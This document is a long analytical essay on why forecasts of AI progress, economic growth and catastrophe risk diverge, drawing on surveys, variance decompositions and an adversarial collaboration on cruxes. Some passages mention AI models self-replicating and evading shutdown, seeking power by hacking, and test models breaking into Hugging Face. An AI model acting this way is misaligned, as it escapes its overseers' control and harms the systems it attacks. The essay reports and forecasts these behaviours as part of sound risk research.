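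Concentration helps most with monitoring. Barnett and Scher observe that frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects hard to hide from rival states. But inspecting only the five largest owners would not be enough, because the other 29% of the world's compute comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though it is spread among many owners. Even the median estimate of chips smuggled into China exceeds SpaceXAI's entire supply. Inspectors might do better to record chips as they leave TSMC's factories, before they are dispersed.

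Inspecting data centres cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Monitoring large training runs would give defenders a few months' notice of such abilities before they had to assume that attackers had them too.

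### Who could check a dominant developer?

Concentration also removes rivals who could expose or resist an abuse of power. Barnett and Scher's ratings of two possible futures show a trade-off between this danger and misuse by criminals and terrorists. If a single US national project leads AI development, they rate the risk of misuse as low, because the government can impose safeguards and few others have the technology, but they rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. If there are many private developers and light regulation, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the other two as moderate. These ratings are judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of concentration because the two futures also differ in how much control the government has.

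A fast takeoff can cause concentration as well as result from it, and it would make any lead more dangerous. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer with a four-month lead has 2.5 times as much as its rivals. If automated research raised growth to 225-fold a year, the same lead would mean 6 times as much. The lead might also lengthen, because the leader would have better automated researchers than its rivals and could keep them private, so that rivals could not distil them.

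The companies that own the chips would be one check on such a developer. A takeoff inside Anthropic would run largely on chips belonging to Amazon and Google, and Google has a competing laboratory. Either company could demand influence in return for more compute, or refuse to supply it. Google DeepMind runs on its parent company's chips, so a takeoff there would not face this check.

The arguments for and against concentration conflict less than they seem to, because one is about where the hardware is and the other is about who controls it. Inspectors can monitor computing power more easily when it comes from few factories and sits in large data centres, while abuse of power becomes more likely when few people decide what the AI does. A small number of data centres could serve many independent developers or answer to several governments, which would make monitoring easy without giving anyone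 sole control. Companies that rent out chips already provide a little of that separation, but they do so for commercial reasons and could stop.

### What concentration adds to scaling and policy

The concentration of computing power is mostly a downstream variable, in the sense that someone who knew the returns to scaling and every government's policies could predict much about it. Strong returns to scaling favour a few large developers, and export controls largely explain why China has so little compute for an economy of its size.

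Also knowing how concentrated computing power is would improve a forecast of arrival dates only slightly. If each of the five leading developers split into ten equal companies that shared nothing, the largest new company would have a tenth of the compute that OpenAI has now. By the earlier calculation, this would set the frontier back by at most about ten months. Even this extreme case is small compared with the decades that separate forecasters. Sarma and colleagues could therefore leave concentration out of their cruxes about timelines without losing much.

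Forecasts about power are different because companies can change who controls AI through decisions that neither scaling nor policy dictates. SpaceX chose to rent a data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, and Moonshot and Amazon chose to publish their models' weights. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from users everywhere within hours. No government could have withdrawn Kimi K3.1 Pro from all its users once people had copies, even though the same scaling laws and export controls applied to both models.

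## Do beliefs about AI progress explain beliefs about its effects?

AI's effects on growth, jobs and safety may depend on much besides its capabilities, so two people who agree about how good AI will be in 2030 may still disagree about what it will do to the world. Researchers can test this by asking people to assume a particular level of progress and then forecast the consequences. Any disagreement that remains must come from something other than their beliefs about how much AI will progress.

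### Five groups and three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind, run between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

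Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional by the end of 2030.

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
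- Rapid progress: no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, which can also finish years of research in months or days and write a prize-winning novel.

The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using these capabilities. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows their median forecasts for the United States. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

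| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

These changes are large but not unprecedented. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, superforecasters expected growth of 4.0%, the public 4.5%, and industry and policy experts, combined into one group, 5.3%. No group's median came near the 30% that some economic models produce.

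A rough calculation shows how little the economists' growth forecasts depend on their views about AI progress. Weighting the three medians for the late 2020s by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

which matches their overall forecast. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and shrank the other two in proportion, the answer would rise only to 2.8%. If they left the probability at 14% but came to expect 30% growth in that scenario, it would rise to 6.2%.

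The Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The panel's experts, who answer monthly surveys over three years, are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI companies or on AI policy. Karger and colleagues report these medians from the shorter survey.

| LEAP group | Probability of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2030 overall |
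|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 23% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than economists did, but expected it to have a much larger effect on the economy. The median probability of rapid progress was 20% among LEAP's economists and 10% among economists in the main survey, but the two groups had the same overall growth forecast.

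### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues measured the sources of disagreement by breaking up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking a forecaster F at random, then a scenario S, then an outcome Y from that forecaster's beliefs about that scenario. With E for an average and V for a variance, the total splits into four parts:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | S, F)] + E[V(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[V(E[Y | S] | F)] + V(E[E[Y | S] | F])

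The table gives the parts in the same order, with economists' shares of the total.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
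| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from uncertainty that individual forecasters report. Within the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters, beliefs about what AI would do to the economy account for more than fifty times as much as beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

That ratio depends heavily on how much the scenarios differ in their average outcome. The researchers merged slow and moderate progress for this calculation, which leaves two scenarios, and the last part of the formula then simplifies to

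V(p) × g²

where p is the probability that each forecaster gives to rapid progress and g is the gap in average outcome between rapid progress and the merged scenario. In the paper's worked example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Another gives it 10% and expects 6% and 2.4%. The variance of p is 0.15², or 0.0225, and g is 5.36 points once each forecaster counts in proportion to the probability they give the scenario. The product is 0.65, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario makes up only 3%, so these two disagree mainly about progress.

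In the economists' actual forecasts for 2030, g is only about one point. With everything else unchanged, it would have to be about seven times as large for disagreement about progress to matter as much as disagreement about effects. The researchers suspect that respondents may have relied too much on the historical data shown beside each question, which would make g too small. But even tripling g would multiply the last part only by nine, to a few per cent of the total.

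Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about progress, because economists differed most over how likely slow progress was. Suppose one economist divides the merged scenario 60:40 between slow and moderate and another divides it 20:80. Even if both accepted the median growth forecast for each scenario, their growth forecasts for the merged scenario would differ by 0.24 points. The typical spread between economists in the merged scenario is about half a point, so differences in how they divide it could explain some of that spread but probably not most.

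The paper's conclusion is about long-run effects, but its evidence is weaker for 2050 than for 2030. The scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030, so two economists who assume the same progress until then may expect very different AI in 2050. The calculation would attribute the resulting difference in their forecasts to a disagreement about economics. That may be one reason why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050 but only 12% for 2030.

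Some of the disagreement looks like a real difference in economic outlook. Nearly a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if progress was rapid. Their median forecast for the participation rate in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. This minority seems to think very capable AI would replace workers on a large scale, while the majority seems to think most displaced workers would find other work.

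### Is the disagreement about the AI?

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion based on published forecasts. He thinks the forecasters mostly share the same economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts, whose estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, calculates that by 2035 the gap between the extremes would be worth nearly a quadrillion dollars.

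The lowest forecast, by Daron Acemoglu, shows why. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each would save 27% of its labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total gain in productivity over the decade is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

or 0.07% a year. These figures describe AI as it was in about 2023. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts similarly assume that AI will stop improving. At the other end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would automate all work within twenty years, and got growth of 18% a year. A reader could accept both calculations and believe either forecast, depending on what they expected of AI.

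The two conclusions can be reconciled. If everyone agreed that full automation would bring 18% growth, g would be about sixteen points instead of one, and beliefs about progress would dominate the disagreement, as Cunningham says. But most of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed don't agree with that forecast. They expected 3.5% growth in a world where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In GATE, a growth model from Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Differences in capability alone can't explain that gap, though Karger and colleagues' sample may have included too few people with extreme views about AI to represent the public debate.

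Cunningham's own evidence also suggests that beliefs about AI capability don't fully explain beliefs about its economic effects. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic statistics. He suggests that averaging may hide the views of a few forecasters who expect an upheaval. People who build a model also don't always believe its output. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect 30% growth within ten years.

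### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Expected rates of catastrophe vary with AI progress much more than expected growth does. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these answers.

| By the end of | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
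|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100. Experts attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% of the total risk in the slow-progress scenario.

Even so, beliefs about progress to 2030 can explain only part of the disagreement about risk. Suppose two people accept the panel's risk figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and treat everything short of rapid progress as slow. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 4.4%. Moving from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply the risk by five. Anyone whose estimate is 0.1% or 50% must reject the panel's conditional figures, because any mixture of them falls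 between 2% and 10%.

Rapid progress may not account for all of the eight-percentage-point difference in risk in the table. The institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk. Worlds with rapid progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, some of which could be dangerous in themselves. In the invented example below, half of all possible worlds are tense, with governments racing to build military AI, and half are calm. Progress is rapid in 80% of the tense worlds and 20% of the calm ones.

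| World | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 6% | 12% |
| Calm | 1% | 2% |

Most worlds with rapid progress are tense, so their average risk is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10%. Most worlds with slow progress are calm, so their average risk is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2%. These averages match the panel's figures for 2100, but rapid progress only doubles the risk in both tense and calm worlds. If an outside force set the pace of progress in every world, the risk would be 7% with rapid progress and 3.5% with slow progress. A policy that slowed AI without reducing the tension would therefore halve the risk. Someone who attributed the whole gap between 10% and 2% to the pace of progress would expect the policy to cut the risk by four fifths.

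The panel's figures could also understate the danger of speed itself. If developers who solve their safety problems advance faster because customers trust their products, rapid progress would be more common in the safer worlds.

Karger and colleagues attach the same warning to their estimate of lost jobs. Economists expected labor force participation to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 if AI progress was rapid and by 2.8 if it was slow. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They explain in a footnote that the scenarios may differ in more than AI's capabilities, so the figure doesn't cleanly isolate AI's causal effect.

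### What respondents took the scenarios to mean

LEAP's first survey used much the same three scenarios, and critics objected that the slow one was close to human-level AI and left no option for people who expected less. One of the institute's researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some respondents complained instead that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

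Another criticism was that the institute had reported the survey's answers as probabilities, when the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who sees a 51% chance that every panellist will choose rapid progress, and a 49% chance that none will, could reasonably answer either 51% or 100%. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most popular choice.

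Each scenario bundles many abilities together, and rewording the scenarios can't fix this. If AI surpasses every software engineer by 2030 while robots still struggle with dishwashers, respondents have to decide which scenario that resembles. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They conclude that differences of interpretation explain little of the disagreement within scenarios. That seems reasonable for most of their respondents, but growth depends heavily on how much AI can do in the physical world, so even modest differences in what people assumed about this could matter.

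### Why diffusion may be a separate driver

When economists explained why very capable AI would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Acemoglu's formula multiplies capability by adoption. If AI could affect every task but firms automated only 23% of them, the gain over ten years would rise from 0.7% to 3.5%, or to about 15% if firms automated them all.

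The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and saw large gains only decades later, after redesigning their buildings and production lines around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in fields like medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and people have good reason to be careful.

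This position doesn't require pessimism about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Part of their case is still about capability, because they also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The economist Charles Jones similarly thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that it will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade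 or two at least* (2026).

If diffusion has causes of its own, the same AI should have different effects in different places. Cunningham summarises an International Monetary Fund projection in which Luxembourg gains over four times as much productivity from AI as Romania, largely because more of its people work in offices and finance. The same research suggests that regulation could cut Europe's gains by over 30%. These figures are projections, but a similar contrast already exists inside the United States. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing about three workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. In the third quarter, only 16% of American employees used AI at work every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). OpenAI has better models than its customers and pays less to run them, but those advantages seem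 too small to explain the difference in use.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The usual reply is that the decades electricity took to spread are a poor guide if AI becomes capable enough. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI that can do any office job could help a company adopt it. It could use the company's existing software, learn its procedures, train the staff, and write code to connect old computer systems. If established firms still refused to change, new ones staffed mostly by AI could take their customers. Diffusion would then be slow only until AI reached some threshold of capability.

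Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* offers some support from simulations. Adding obstacles to GATE, such as labour market friction and investor uncertainty, slowed growth less than the modellers had expected. They still advise only moderate confidence, and don't rule out either explosive growth or its absence. The simulations can test only the obstacles the modellers thought to include, and a shortage of labour isn't always the obstacle. A hospital may hold back from using AI because it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake, and improving the AI can't resolve that legal question.

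The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey accept part of this reply. In 2024 people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours. The median economist expected that share to reach 8% by 2030 if AI progress was slow and 24% if it was rapid, but expected economic growth to be only 2.0% and 3.3% in the same two scenarios. The economists think more capable AI will be used much more, but they doubt that the extra use will affect the economy as much. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation for a similar reason.

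Adoption figures from 2026 are consistent with either view. A quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). An estimate for all US firms from the start of 2024 was under 5%, though the surveys may not be strictly comparable. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which suggests that the most enthusiastic customers were using far more AI while many others barely used it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that pattern to last, while their critics would expect it to last only until AI can do whole jobs without supervision.

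The delay between AI gaining a new ability and ordinary firms using it would be more informative than the level of adoption. If that delay shrinks as AI improves, even in cautious and heavily regulated industries, diffusion is mostly a consequence of capability. If it shrinks in software companies but not in hospitals and courts, diffusion has causes of its own and is an independent driver, at least for economic effects.

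For some of the most serious risks, how quickly people adopt AI may hardly matter. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before any customer had to decide whether to adopt them. Slow adoption gives workers and legislators time to adjust, but it offers little protection from a system that causes harm before it is released.

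## Does settling a crux bring the two sides closer?

Economists who assumed the same AI progress still disagreed about growth. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more demanding test on people who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 of them to argue for eight weeks and to look for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The results were published by the institute in 2024 and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

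### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who, in an earlier tournament, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

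Participants forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for a million years. They read background material, debated on a forum, and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well.

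| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The two sides' median estimates ended five points closer, but persuasion accounts for little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because officials and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's median rose while its mean fell.

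### Two ways to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one due to resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and an hour on each of the other four. For each one they estimated the chance that the event would happen (C), and the chance of catastrophe (U) if it did. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't:

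P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

Value of information measures how much the answer should change one person's forecast. It uses a standard measure of the distance between an old probability p and a new one q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of a question is the average distance the forecast will move, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

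VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C)‖P(U))

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of the question to her is

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

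Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, and this question is worth about 2% of that. A question is worth nothing if its answer wouldn't change the forecast. For example, one sceptic in the project's data (in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*) put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not AI came to play a large part in major cyberattacks.

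Value of discrimination measures whether the answer should bring two people closer. The disagreement between forecasts a and b is the distance in both directions:

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

VOD = D now − (p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not C)

Here p combines the two people's probabilities for C, using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should end up closer, and a negative one further apart.

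### A gap of 22.7 points

The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The middle-ranked pair for this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
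|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. The value of discrimination is therefore

0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) = 0.026

or a little over 5% of their present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap to get their headline figure of 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps themselves gives an even smaller narrowing, of about 1.0.

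Blake hardly moves, so the gap shrinks only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Yael puts the chance that METR finds something at 31.5%. At that probability the average future gap is still 22.7 points, so she wouldn't expect it to shrink. The expected narrowing appears only when her estimate is combined with Blake's lower one.

People with consistent forecasts can't expect the answer to a question to move their forecasts in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change them now. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. A good crux needs people who disagree about how likely an event is but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented case in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030 and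 at less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Settling that question would remove 99% of their disagreement.

Real opponents rarely disagree in this way. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often had similar expectations of AI over the next few years but very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average would then exceed 0.1%. But sceptics could move further than they expect. The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value to sceptics using the concerned group's probabilities, it rose about 120-fold. If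 the concerned group is right, many sceptics will be surprised. Even then, a sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would be 24 percentage points below someone at 25%.

### What each side wanted to know

The questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. The table gives medians, with value of information as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

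| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | Grows 10.3% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% | Shrinks 2.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | Grows 2.0% |
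| METR finds AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | Shrinks 5.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | Shrinks 0.6% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% | No change |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | Shrinks 0.1% |

Four of the concerned group's top five questions were about alignment or dangerous capabilities. The sceptics cared more about whether a weapon capable of killing everyone would exist, and about AI seeking power in the real world. With eleven people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group when the researchers resampled the participants, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

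Settling a question can also move people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would go to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, or to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, so Riley would most likely become more worried and the gap would widen.

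Growth of 4% a year had no value as a crux for the median member of either group. Many participants saw no clear connection between such growth and catastrophe, and several pointed out that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI. AI writing published review articles and popular apps by itself also had no value to the median member of either group, and nor did a law requiring tests before release. A milestone is a poor crux if both sides can fit it into what they already believe. The concerned group already expected AI to become very capable, and the sceptics didn't think that capability alone was dangerous.

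Much larger economic effects did matter, at least to the concerned group. Their most valuable question, and the only one with a later deadline, was whether the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, since it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since people could profit that much from AI only if they were controlling it well. The remaining four saw no effect. Learning the answer would therefore tend to push the groups further apart.

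The two groups agreed about when AI would become capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They put the chance of a decision not to use powerful AI widely at 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%. The sceptics also saw no strong reason to expect AI to develop goals that involve killing people. In terms of the seven cruxes, the groups disagreed much more about diffusion and alignment difficulty than about timelines.

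Sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. One of their more valuable questions was whether a developer would disable or destroy an expensive model after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The break-ins by AI models in July 2026 resemble that scenario. But even if the whole scenario happened, the median sceptic's estimate would be only 0.20%, compared with 0.12% if it didn't.

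### Why the results can't be added up

Nobody gave forecasts that assumed two or more events together, so we can't conclude that short-term events explain only a twentieth of the disagreement, or that twenty good questions would explain all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute says "we do not know how correlated each question is". It points out that if METR finds AI seeking power, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy new AI.

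Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe has a 40% chance if AI becomes dangerous and governments also fail to respond, and no chance otherwise. The two conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, so the overall risk is 10%. Learning whether one condition is met provides 23% of the maximum information. Learning about both provides 48%, slightly more than the sum. But if the second question only reworded the first, learning both answers would still provide only 23%.

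The collaboration therefore shows that settling any single question it tried would do little to close the gap. It does not show how far the groups would converge by 2030 if many events all favoured one side, which is the most likely way the debate would be settled, if it ever is.

The forecasts were also unstable. In a ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. When participants spent an hour on the same question, the answer was 17%, lower than their original estimate. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to change their estimates only a little, but one halved an estimate of 60% during the project, partly because people had started to take the risk seriously. The 1.2-point figure measures how much people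 thought they would update, so the real change could be much larger.

### A survey and a podcast

Field's survey of 111 AI experts covered more people than the adversarial collaboration, but in less depth, and it included a small persuasion experiment. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence that arguments don't change people's minds, because each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

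Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the claim that AIs with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and resist being turned off. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more about safety. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against Field's explanation, since its sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk near 0.1%. Field's comparison between professions is also weak, because at most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme in which he did the study.

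Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews, which avoided the problem of recruiting people. They released the study in December 2025, and the latest version covers 493 episodes up to March 2026 and 1,943 conclusions about AI. They used language models to separate root disagreements from derivative ones and to sort the premises behind each conclusion into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

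On existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements. For forecasts, the shares were 11% and 26%. Current facts were the most common kind of premise, at 39%, but made up only 19% of the root disagreements. Values made up 11% of the root disagreements, also less than their share of the premises. A typical pessimist argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. A typical optimist saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, or argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. If this is right, more data about today's models will do less to settle the disagreement than research into what causes AI to behave dangerously.

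The sample is large but narrow, since the guests on one podcast are mostly people who like to discuss science and technology. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. This suggests the models extracted the reasoning well, but it doesn't test whether they correctly decided which clashes were roots.

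Koçak and colleagues treat the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that the dispute is not mainly moral. It does give that view some support, but its participants were forecasting probabilities, and a crux for a forecast may not be a crux for a decision. People can agree on a probability while disagreeing about what risks are worth taking. They can also favour the same policies at very different probabilities. One sceptic, for example, thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

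### Why the gap persists

Some of the disagreement seems to come from which outcome people expect by default. Sceptics tended to ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to ask what would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose that five independent steps each have an even chance. If catastrophe requires all five, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people could therefore agree about how uncertain each step is and still reach estimates at opposite extremes.

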